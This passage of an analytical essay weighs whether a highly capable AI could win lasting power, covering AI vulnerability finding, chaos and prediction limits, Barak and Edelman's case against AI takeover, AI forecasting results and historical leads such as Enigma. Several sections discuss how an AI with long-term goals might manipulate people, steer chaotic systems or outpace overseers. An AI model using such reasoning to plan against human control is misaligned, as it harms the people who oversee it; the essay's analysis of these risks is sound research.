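| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited only after disclosure | 2.5 | 7 |

Zero-days, the subject of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, rose by about 40%, while attacks on flaws that were already public almost tripled. Most of the increase therefore came through slow patching, which the model assumes does not happen. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to use AI to turn published flaws into working attacks than to discover new flaws.

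Better detection of attacks or a larger number of attackers might also explain part of the rise. But the rise fits a forecast by Google Cloud's chief operating officer. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) predicts that AI will eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, with a "critical window of risk" during the transition.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

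In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so that they can search critical software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the figures for 2 November:

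| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people outside Anthropic | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a "staggering failure" and notes that in two months Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to the ledger but only 15 fixes. Comparing 217 with 37,966 is unfair, because nobody had yet checked most of those candidates. The ledger was also out of date. VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, and Anthropic had confirmed 629 fixes by 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is about 12% of the flaws it had disclosed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger also omits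 flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

Even so, people are fixing flaws much more slowly than AI is finding them. Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers, and each report takes time to check, even if it turns out to be wrong. Of 34 published reports from an automated Anthropic scanner, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine still to assess. Since late October, they have asked people to report curl's less serious flaws publicly so that more volunteers can help.

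Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Many of these may have been trivial, but a company that owns the code and employs the engineers is better placed to fix flaws than an outsider who can only report them.

The ledger can also be used to estimate roughly how thoroughly defenders are searching. If two searches are independent, the share of one searcher's finds that others have also made estimates the share of all flaws that the others find. About 1,650 of Anthropic's findings were duplicates, which is 4% of all the candidates, or 22% of the 7,349 that Anthropic had made public. Both figures are well below one half, which would put software on the part of the curve where more searching by both sides helps attackers. The estimate is crude because some duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, and others may have gone unnoticed.

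So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws that AI finds. In July, a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was helping research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the general rate of 1.4%. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance, and attackers had only a few months to use many of these flaws.

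### From disclosure to attack

A fix also helps attackers, who can study it to find the flaw and then attack organisations that haven't installed it. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

Other companies report much shorter times. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 puts most first attacks within seven days. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) followed 332 exploited flaws between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers began using 36% of them within a day of publication, 27% after two to seven days, and 22% after eight to 30 days. These figures are hard to reconcile with a median of 80 days unless the companies are counting different sets of flaws. Only VulnCheck compares one period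 with another.

If CrowdSec's sample is typical, an organisation that takes 30 days to install each fix will still be unpatched when attacks begin on 85% of exploited flaws. Taking a week reduces this to 63%, and taking a day to 36%. The first attack may hit somebody else, so a slow organisation may still install the fix before it is attacked, but this is less likely when many groups attack at once. After an AI agent found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust, Google's researchers saw one group exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven.

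Another example came in November from OpenEMR, a free patient-records system that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR flaws and set up decoy copies in seven countries. Attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days. None of the flaws appeared on the official US list, so a clinic that relied on that list would have had no warning.

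### Organisations that patch late

Many organisations don't install fixes even for flaws they know attackers are using. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports that the telecommunications company Verizon looked at flaws that scans had detected in organisations' systems and that were on the official US list of flaws attackers are known to have used. Organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of them, and were taking longer to fix them than before.

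Organisations often have understandable reasons to delay installing fixes. A hospital may be unable to switch off a machine that is treating patients, and a factory may worry that an update will stop its production line. But the delays can last for years. According to Zero Day Clock's data, attackers were still trying flaws published in 2017 and 2018 in the first week of September 2026. Such attacks need no superhuman ability, and better search tools for defenders won't stop them, because the flaws are already known and fixes for them exist.

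In the flaw model, better tools can favour defence only if defenders fix half the flaws in time. Verizon's 26% is well below that, but it isn't quite the same measure, because it covers only flaws that attackers are known to use, and an organisation that hasn't fixed a flaw may have blocked access to it in some other way. Still, the comparison suggests that many organisations would gain more from installing fixes sooner than from finding more flaws.

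Nobody can install every fix immediately, so defenders have to choose. At an exploited share of 1.4%, only about one flaw in 70 needs an urgent fix, but defenders have to predict which one. A June 2026 directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tells federal agencies to consider four things:

- whether the system is reachable from the internet
- whether attackers are already using the flaw
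- whether they could automate the attack
- how much control they would gain

In the worst cases, agencies must fix the flaw within three days and check whether someone has already broken in.

Attackers can read the directive too, and may turn to flaws that defenders have given low priority. However, the directive prioritises the flaws that are most useful to attackers. An attacker who has to settle for a flaw that is hard to reach and gives little control is worse off, even if the defender never fixes it.

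### Cryptography

Defence long seemed secure in cryptography. A computer can encrypt a message with a good cipher in a fraction of a second, while the best known attack would take longer than the age of the universe. But few ciphers come with a proof that no faster attack exists. Cryptographers trust them mainly because many capable people have tried to break them and failed.

AI could weaken that trust by finding an attack that human reviewers missed. For example, an AI system might find a way to halve the key strength of a new scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or software update.

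Halving the key strength reduces an attacker's work by far more than half. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of steps an attack needs. Dropping from 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts an attack from about 3 × 10^38 steps to about 2 × 10^19.

If nobody has deployed the scheme yet, its designers can withdraw it and the attack does no damage. But a hostile government that found the attack first could keep quiet until the scheme was in use around the world. Replacing a broken signature scheme can take years, because every device that relies on it needs an update. Even a quick replacement for a broken encryption scheme would not protect messages that an attacker had already recorded.

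The failure of one new scheme would make years of human review weaker evidence of safety. It wouldn't mean that older, better-tested schemes would fail too, or that the pseudo-random generators that can hide a player's choices from a superhuman predictor were unsafe. Reviewers could run the same AI systems on other new schemes before anyone depends on them. A scheme that survives this deserves more trust than one that only people have tested, unless attackers have a much stronger model than the reviewers.

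## How far ahead can better prediction reach?

Some things are hard to predict even when nobody is trying to hide them. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two starting points too close to tell apart soon lead to very different results. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, illustrates this with a simplified game of pinball.

Three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with 5 cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces off the disks without losing speed. The player tries to keep it bouncing between them for as long as possible. A small error in the player's aim grows at each bounce:

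1. The ball arrives a tiny distance d to one side of its intended path.
2. Because the disk is round, the ball strikes it at a slightly different angle. The difference is at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius.
3. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so the bounce doubles the difference. The actual and intended paths now spread apart at an angle of at least 2d/R.
4. The next disk is at least a distance L away. By the time the ball gets there, the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart.

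With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce makes the error at least five times as large, so after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom, 10^−10 m, becomes 2.4 cm, so a ball aimed at the centre of a disk would miss the disk.

### What more precision buys

The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast is no better than a simple average of past outcomes. If errors grow at a steady exponential rate λ, then roughly

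prediction horizon = ln(tolerable error / initial error) / λ.

In the pinball example, λ is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 2 cm, the formula gives these horizons:

| Initial error | Horizon in bounces |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.9 |
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.01 mm | 4.7 |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 |

Making the initial error ten times smaller always adds about 1.4 bounces (ln 10 / ln 5) to the prediction. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes such gains as logarithmic. A more intelligent player could design better cameras and launchers, but would still gain about 1.4 bounces from each tenfold reduction in error.

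Heninger treats the width of an atom as a quantum limit on precision. For something as heavy as a pinball, the uncertainty principle allows much more precision, perhaps 10^−17 m. But that ten-millionfold improvement would extend the prediction by only ten bounces, so the mistake hardly affects the argument.

### Weather and people

Weather is the best-known chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson put its prediction horizon at about 10 days, after which simulations do worse than historical averages for the same place. They note that short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly constant rate, and guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder.

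AI has improved weather forecasts without removing this obstacle. Google DeepMind's GenCast, which learned from about 40 years of weather records, forecasts 15 days ahead. In 2024 its developers reported that it beat the leading conventional system on most measures. Such a model can avoid errors from simplified physics, but it can't recover details that the measurements missed. If forecast errors double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times more precisely would extend the forecast horizon by about 6.6 days. The real gain would probably be smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster than errors in large ones.

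Averages can remain predictable beyond the prediction horizon. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next June, but we know from past records how often it rains there in June. Heninger and Johnson point out that for some chaotic systems even the averages can't be predicted, because the system's typical behaviour also changes unpredictably.

The horizon also varies enormously between systems. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that the slow movement of rock inside the Earth may be chaotic, but that errors in predicting it probably take at least 100,000 years to grow noticeably. In networks of neurons, errors typically grow within a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain might soon stop matching the original. The same page concludes that an AI could not carry out a plan to cause human extinction by making one carefully chosen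 remark that changes a listener's tone of voice and sets off a long chain of events.

That is a good argument against plans that need detailed predictions, but most manipulation doesn't need them. A salesperson needs only a fair idea of how customers usually respond. The students who played rock-paper-scissors tended to repeat a winning move, even though their brains were as chaotic as anyone's.

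### Barak and Edelman's argument

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman build a broader argument on the same limits. In a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, they accept that AI will surpass people at many tasks and that someone may build a powerful AI with long-term goals. They doubt that such a system would overpower humanity, for the following reasons:

1. Cognitive skill improves forecasts a great deal over short horizons. Further ahead, even the best forecast is hardly better than a simple rule of thumb, so extra skill gains less.
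2. AI will therefore have its largest advantages in short-term work, such as engineering or finding security flaws, where people can judge each product on its own merits.
3. People can get this work from AI systems that have no long-term goals.
4. An AI with long-term goals would therefore face people who have powerful short-term AI to help them.
5. Its only remaining advantage would be in long-term strategy, where extra skill gains the least.

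"Long-term" here describes goals that require planning across many years, many people and many complicated events, as taking over the world would. Winning a chess game counts as short-term. So does designing a bridge, even one that has to stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it.

Barak and Edelman compare a company run by a human with AI advisers to one run by an AI. An AI adviser could suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human chief executive could check whether market share rose. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy that nobody could justify without working through an enormous tree of moves and replies, like a queen sacrifice in chess, and the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to work well, so the AI chief executive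 would have little advantage over a human with AI advisers.

Skill plausibly helps less at long horizons, but AI Impacts argues that the length of time matters less than how chaotic the system is. An astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, while a pinball player can't predict the next ten seconds. Finding the best rules of thumb for a chaotic system can still take a lot of skill. AI Impacts therefore expects the difference between human and AI strategists to be smaller than one might think, but not close to zero.

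A small advantage can also be worth a lot if its holder can use it often. The hedge fund Renaissance Technologies made a fortune by being right only slightly more than half the time, because it placed so many bets. A government makes few decisions as important as whether to go to war, so a slightly better strategist has far fewer chances to benefit.

Comparing AI with AI-assisted humans is better than comparing it with unassisted humans, but the human partner may not contribute much. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and chess engines used to beat engines playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer added anything. An executive who approved every recommendation from a group of AI advisers would likewise add nothing, and the advisers together would be setting the company's strategy.

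People would also have to be able to trust their short-term systems. Barak and Edelman accept that training an AI on short tasks could accidentally produce one with long-term goals, though they expect preventing this to be easier than giving a long-term AI the right goals. Some dangerous acts also don't require long-term strategy. By their definition, breaking into a computer is a short-term task, so their defence against it depends on people using AI to secure the computer first.

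### Swedish executives' test scores

Barak and Edelman argue that long-term decisions depend less on cognitive skill, and they cite as evidence the scores of young men on tests given by the Swedish army. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had matched these scores to the men's later careers. The average score is about 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
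|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would score in the top 0.1% on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above average. Even the people who run the largest companies average less than one standard deviation above. Barak and Edelman doubt that companies are making a mistake by not hiring cleverer executives, given how much they pay the ones they hire.

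The table supports Barak and Edelman's account less than it first seems to. Executives of large companies score almost the same as lawyers. Among chief executives, average scores rise with company size, from 5.8 to 6.7. Running a larger company presumably involves more people and longer plans, so on their account the scores should matter less at larger companies.

The scores could also be moderate because leadership requires several abilities. Suppose a chief executive needs charm as well as intelligence, and the two are unrelated. Among five million men, only about 50 would be in both the top 0.1% for intelligence and the top 1% for charm. Sweden has far more than 50 large companies, so most would have to compromise, even if extra intelligence always improved an executive's decisions. AI Impacts makes a similar point about trade-offs between intelligence and charisma.

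We would learn little about abilities far outside the human range from even a perfect study of executives. Similarly, height makes almost no difference among adults to the distance to the horizon at sea. Someone whose eyes are 1.9 m above the water sees about 6% further than someone whose eyes are 1.7 m above it. But a lookout on a 100 m tower sees more than seven times as far as either of them. The returns to height diminish, since seeing twice as far takes four times the height, but we could not tell from comparing adults how much a tower would help.

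Barak and Edelman reply with an analogy to computing. Once a machine passes a fairly low threshold, it can in principle run any program, and it is then limited by the resources of the whole system. They think humanity passed a similar threshold long ago, and they see no evidence of a higher one. But two computers that can run the same programs can still differ in speed by a factor of a billion, which matters a great deal in a contest with a deadline.

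Their own figures show how far from a human executive an AI might be. They estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, and that future AI systems will train on about a trillion. That is 500,000 years of a worker's reading. (The essay says five million, but that doesn't follow from its other numbers.)

### Do day-long tasks count as long-term planning?

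Barak and Edelman also expected long tasks to be hard to train for. Suppose an AI system learns only from whether it succeeds at the end, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete 100 steps without hitting one only 0.6% of the time, so it will have very few successes to learn from. Chess programs avoid some of this because they can return to an earlier position and try again, which is usually impossible in the real world.

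By late 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This shows that the training problem was less of an obstacle than it looked, at least in software. An agent can run its program every few minutes and undo changes that don't work. If it notices and reverses nine out of ten dead ends in the example above, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to about 61%.

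AI's success at writing software is much weaker evidence about long-term strategy. Barak and Edelman class writing software to meet given requirements as a short-term goal, however long it takes, because people can test the result. A company's plan for the next ten years has no such test. A more informative experiment would be to give the same AI tools to several companies, have AI systems run half of them and people run the rest, and compare the results after some years.

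### AI forecasters against superforecasters

Forecasting tournaments compare people and AI more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which uses the Brier score to grade forecasts on yes-or-no questions about future events. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

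The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published in October 2025, reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, where lower is better. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from early 2026, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that AI would catch up around November 2026.

AI probably caught up sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap like the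 one between them about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so it is less certain that they match superforecasters.

ForecastBench has two types of question. Dataset questions, such as whether a share price or an economic statistic will rise, are generated automatically from public data. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May, and 17 systems were ahead in the preliminary July results. Market questions come from forecasting sites and often concern one-off events that require more judgement. Cassi's system was the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions too.

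The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so they and the newest systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but it warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. This is the main objection in *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. The company has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

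Market questions have another weakness, because entrants can see the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of 527 forecasters reliably beat the price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system could therefore do well by copying the market price, even if it couldn't forecast the event on its own.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the old human baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. The site's staff write the questions, which can ask for a number or a choice among several options as well as a yes or no. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of the ten best bots with ten of the site's professional forecasters, or Pros. A negative score means the bots did worse:

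| Season | Bots' average score per question against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to show which team was better. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring result, so the bots may already have been slightly ahead. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

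*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports on another Metaculus contest, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which was open to the public. On 20 August, before the contest ended, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people.

These contests already resemble the contest Barak and Edelman describe, because many of the people have AI tools. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus' research, notes that the Pros use language models too. It also cites a 991-person experiment in which an assistant based on an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, improved people's accuracy by 24% to 28%. The near tie in the summer was therefore between AI systems and skilled people with some AI help, which fits Barak and Edelman's expectations. But the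 bots scored about −20 only a year earlier, so the tie may be brief, as the bots overtake the Pros. The Forecasting Research Institute also says that superforecasters' accuracy isn't necessarily the limit for AI.

### Does the gap narrow further ahead?

If Barak and Edelman are right, a better forecaster's lead should shrink as the horizon lengthens. Overall tournament scores can't be used to test this, because they combine questions with different horizons, nearly all of them short. ForecastBench puts a system on its main leaderboard only 50 days after it submits its forecasts. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the questions that had resolved were mostly those with the shortest horizons. The 297 questions Metaculus used in the spring were about events between January and May 2026, so none had a horizon longer than about five months.

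The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* is a longer test, following up forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. This could be because forecasting skill mattered little over three years, or because the experts' knowledge made up for the superforecasters' greater skill.

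The superforecasters' results in the Good Judgment Project suggest that skill still matters when forecasting 300 days ahead, though it is unlikely to matter equally for every question. A forecaster who understands how long it takes to build a nuclear reactor can rule out many outcomes for the next five years. But predicting the price of oil on a given day in 2031 may be nearly as hard for the best forecaster as for anyone else.

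### Steering instead of predicting

A planner may not need to see far ahead. Skilled pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. They catch it with the flippers, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. An AI could likewise prefer plans whose results are easy to predict. A plan to buy more computers, for example, depends on far fewer uncertain events than a plan to start a popular revolution.

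Planners can also correct their course. Suppose a pinball player could stop the ball after every four bounces and launch it again with an error of 0.01 mm. The error would grow 625-fold, to about 6 mm, before each relaunch reset it to 0.01 mm. The player could keep the ball in play indefinitely without predicting more than four bounces ahead. Similarly, the driver in Yudkowsky's airport example can get the passenger there without knowing in advance which roads will be blocked.

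Another method is to prepare for several outcomes. If a plan has ten steps and each works with probability 0.7, the whole plan works less than 3% of the time. With one independent backup for each step, equally likely to work, it succeeds about 39% of the time, and with two backups about 76%. This improvement doesn't require the planner to predict better which steps will fail, but it does require the resources to prepare up to three versions of each.

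Chaos can even make a system easier to control, because small nudges have large effects. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to use this. A chaotic system contains many repeating patterns that it could follow forever if nothing disturbed it. Their method is to wait until the system comes close to one of these patterns, then make a tiny adjustment at each step to keep it there.

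A simple example is a number x that changes at each step to 3.9x(1 − x). It normally jumps around chaotically between 0 and 1. If x were exactly 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.7436, it would never change, but an error near that point almost doubles at each step. Suppose x is 0.001 too high. Left alone, it will be 0.0019 too low after one step and 0.0036 too high after two. If the controller instead changes 3.9 to 3.91 for that first step, x lands within about two millionths of the right value. Small corrections like this can then hold it there as long as the controller keeps measuring it.

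These methods considerably weaken the argument that chaos would stop a capable AI from carrying out long plans. But unlike a perfect forecaster, someone using them to control a chaotic system has to keep observing it and acting on it. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions every day as new errors grow.

An opponent can interfere with the planner's repeated corrections. It can cut off the planner's access, change the system between corrections, or make some of its own choices at random so that the planner's forecasts fail sooner. It can also correct its own course, and may need much less foresight to disrupt a plan than the planner needed to make it. Each of the planner's corrections gives the opponent another chance to notice the steering, and a ten-year plan gives it thousands of days on which it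 might do so.

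## When has a temporary lead become permanent power?

The longer a plan takes, the more chances opponents have to disrupt it, so a side with a temporary lead has good reason to finish quickly. Three historical leads ended very differently. The Allies read German naval messages for much of the Second World War. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. A few hundred Spaniards set off the collapse of the two largest states in the Americas.

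### Reading Enigma

German submarines, or U-boats, tried to cut off Britain's supplies by sinking merchant ships in the Atlantic. Admiral Karl Dönitz directed them by radio, in messages enciphered on Enigma machines. *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*, by Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, describes how British codebreakers at Bletchley Park began to read these messages after the British navy captured a machine and its instructions from U-110 in May 1941. Beesly and Knowles had tracked U-boats for the Allies, and Rohwer had served in the German navy.

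When the Allies knew where the U-boats were waiting, they could send convoys around them. Rohwer's figures suggest that this made a large difference:

| Period | Allied access to U-boat messages | Share of convoys U-boats found |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 1941 | Read at once | 4% |
| Rest of 1941 | Read after a short delay | 18% |
| July to December 1942 | Almost none | 34% |
| January 1943 | Often read at once | 20% |

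The last figure is better for the Allies than it looks, because Germany had about 40 U-boats on the convoy routes by then, up from 24 in late 1942.

The gap in 1942 began when the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a new cipher, Triton. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Triton used machines with a fourth rotor, which vastly increased the number of possible settings. Bletchley Park could not read it for ten months. This mattered little at first, because most U-boats were hunting alone off the American coast and needed few orders. The 129 sinkings that the Naval Historical Review gives for June 1942 are therefore poor evidence of how much codebreaking helped. The blackout hurt the Allies mainly after July, when the U-boats returned to the convoy routes.

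Germany was reading Allied messages too. Only 6% to 10% of its decrypts arrived in time to be useful, but those few could be deadly, as the westbound convoy ON 166 found in February 1943:

1. On 18 February German codebreakers learned the convoy's position, and Dönitz ordered a long line of U-boats across its path.
2. On 19 February Bletchley Park read that order, and the Allies sent the convoy south of the line.
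3. The same day, the Germans read a new position for the convoy. Dönitz added four U-boats to the southern end of the line.
4. On 20 February Bletchley Park read this order as well, but a U-boat found the convoy before the next change of route could take effect.

The U-boats sank 15 ships over the next six days. Each side had predicted the other well, and the result depended on whose last message arrived in time.

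Neither side knew that the other was reading its messages. *Ultra in the Atlantic* (Bray, 1994), an edited version of a US Navy internal history, explains why this was hard to discover. An enemy who turns up in the right place may have used spies, aircraft or guesswork. Allied codebreaking also hid German codebreaking. When convoys avoided the U-boats, they weren't where the Germans had predicted, so the Germans didn't seem to have a good source.

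In May 1943 American analysts finally matched three German messages to particular Allied dispatches. The Allies replaced the cipher on 10 June. It had been weak partly because it carried so many routine convoy messages.

### The cost of hiding a source

Intelligence is useful only if somebody acts on it, but every action gives the enemy a clue to its source. In 1941 the British used decrypted messages to find and sink seven German tankers and supply ships. Russell (1980), in *Ultra and the Campaign Against the U-boats in World War II*, suggests that these sinkings may have given the source away. A German inquiry blamed spies and chance, but the navy introduced the Triton cipher in February 1942.

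The sinkings may not have caused the change. Rohwer gives another reason. Daily U-boat radio traffic rose from 473 messages in 1941 to 1,200 in 1942. Using one cipher for so many messages would have made that cipher easier to break, so the navy divided the messages among several.

The Allies accepted considerable limits on how they used their source in order to protect it. The American headquarters wanted a second explanation for each attack, such as an aircraft sighting or a radio bearing, and did not tell commanders at sea that it was reading Enigma. In 1943 the head of the Royal Navy opposed American plans to attack the submarines that refuelled other U-boats. According to Weapons and Warfare, he feared that losing the source would raise shipping losses by 50% to 100%.

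The value of such caution depends on how long the contest lasts. Suppose that rerouting convoys saves 20 ships a month and carries a 1% monthly risk of losing the source. Using the same intelligence to attack U-boats as well raises the savings to 30 ships a month and the risk to 5%.

| | Reroute only | Reroute and attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ships saved if the war never ends | 2,000 | 600 |
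| Expected ships saved if it ends in 12 months | 227 | 276 |

A side that expects to win soon can risk using its best secrets more freely. Knowles, who ran the American U-boat tracking room, describes doing this when quick victory had become urgent. His team sent forces to a refuelling point in the South Atlantic with only a doubtful sighting and a partial radio bearing to hide the real source. The forces sank a tanker and, as he remembered it, two other U-boats. A U-boat escaped, and its commander questioned whether German communications were safe, but his superiors trusted the cipher.

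### Radar against detectors

The Allies' lead in radar was easier to notice than their lead in codebreaking, and Germany kept finding ways to counter it. *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, an official 1946 analysis, describes several rounds of this contest. In June 1942, British aircraft with radar and searchlights began attacking U-boats that surfaced at night. Germany responded with Metox, a receiver that picked up radar signals and gave crews time to dive, and U-boat sightings in the Bay of Biscay fell sharply.

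Early in 1943 the Allies introduced radar with a wavelength of 10 cm, which Metox could not detect. Germany captured one of these sets in March, and its scientists soon worked out how it operated, but U-boat headquarters took until September to realise that aircraft were using it against submarines. Before then, headquarters suspected infrared detectors, then decided that aircraft were homing in on signals from Metox itself and banned its use. The U-boats had no really effective receiver for the new radar until April 1944.

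Germany responded much faster the next time. In January 1944 it recovered a 3 cm radar set from a crashed bomber and began work on a receiver before this radar had found many U-boats.

A countermeasure can also do damage by frightening people. When Allied crews heard about the new German receivers, several squadrons switched off their radar, although they would still have found more U-boats with it on. Based on earlier results, analysts would have expected 149 contacts on night flights over the Bay of Biscay between October 1943 and January 1944. Crews sighted 46 U-boats, so the receivers could have prevented at most 69% of the expected sightings.

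### How the Allies kept their advantage

Dönitz withdrew his U-boats from the main North Atlantic convoy routes in May 1943. Rohwer ranks codebreaking first among the causes and thinks the turning point would have come months later without it. Beesly thinks the Allies would still have won, but with greater losses. More escorts, long-range aircraft and small aircraft carriers also helped, so codebreaking probably sped up the victory without deciding who won.

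The U-boats were recovering when the war ended. Many had a snorkel, a tube that let them run their diesel engines underwater. The snorkel cut the range at which radar could detect them to about a third. Germany was also building a much faster submarine, the Type XXI, and testing radio transmissions too short for the Allies to locate easily. Bray reports that more U-boats were off the coasts of the United States and Canada in the last weeks of the war than at any time in the previous two and a half years.

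Only one Type XXI submarine went on patrol before Germany surrendered. The Allies made their advantage permanent by occupying the country that was building these submarines. If the war had lasted two more years, they might have had to fight for control of the Atlantic again.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, much sooner than American analysts had expected. *CIA Missed Stalins Bomb* traces how the forecasts changed:

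| Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | Same as in July 1948 |

In July 1948, CIA analysts thought the American nuclear monopoly would most likely last another five years, but it lasted only 14 months. Even the date that *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* calls the earliest "remotely possible" one was too late. The analysts' forecasts had become more precise but less accurate. The National Security Archive blames the poor forecasts partly on the CIA office's preoccupation with Soviet intentions, which meant nuclear work got little attention.

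Spying helped the Soviet Union catch up, as did the knowledge that a bomb was possible. The next gap was shorter. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that a Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953 came nine months after the first American one. The Soviet device was far less powerful, however, and the Soviet Union did not test a design comparable to the American one until November 1955, so by that measure the lead was three years.

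The United States never turned its nuclear monopoly into lasting control, partly because it had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and 50 two years later. These could have destroyed many cities but might not have stopped the Soviet army from occupying western Europe. Permanent control would also have required inspecting or governing the Soviet Union, a vast country whose leaders would have had strong reasons to hide a new weapons programme.

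American leaders also had limits on what they were willing to do. John von Neumann, who proved the minimax theorem, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its own arsenal. President Truman's government instead proposed in 1946 that an international authority should control atomic energy, after which the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the terms. In this case a large technical lead did not produce permanent power by itself, though we can't tell whether a more ruthless government could have kept the monopoly.

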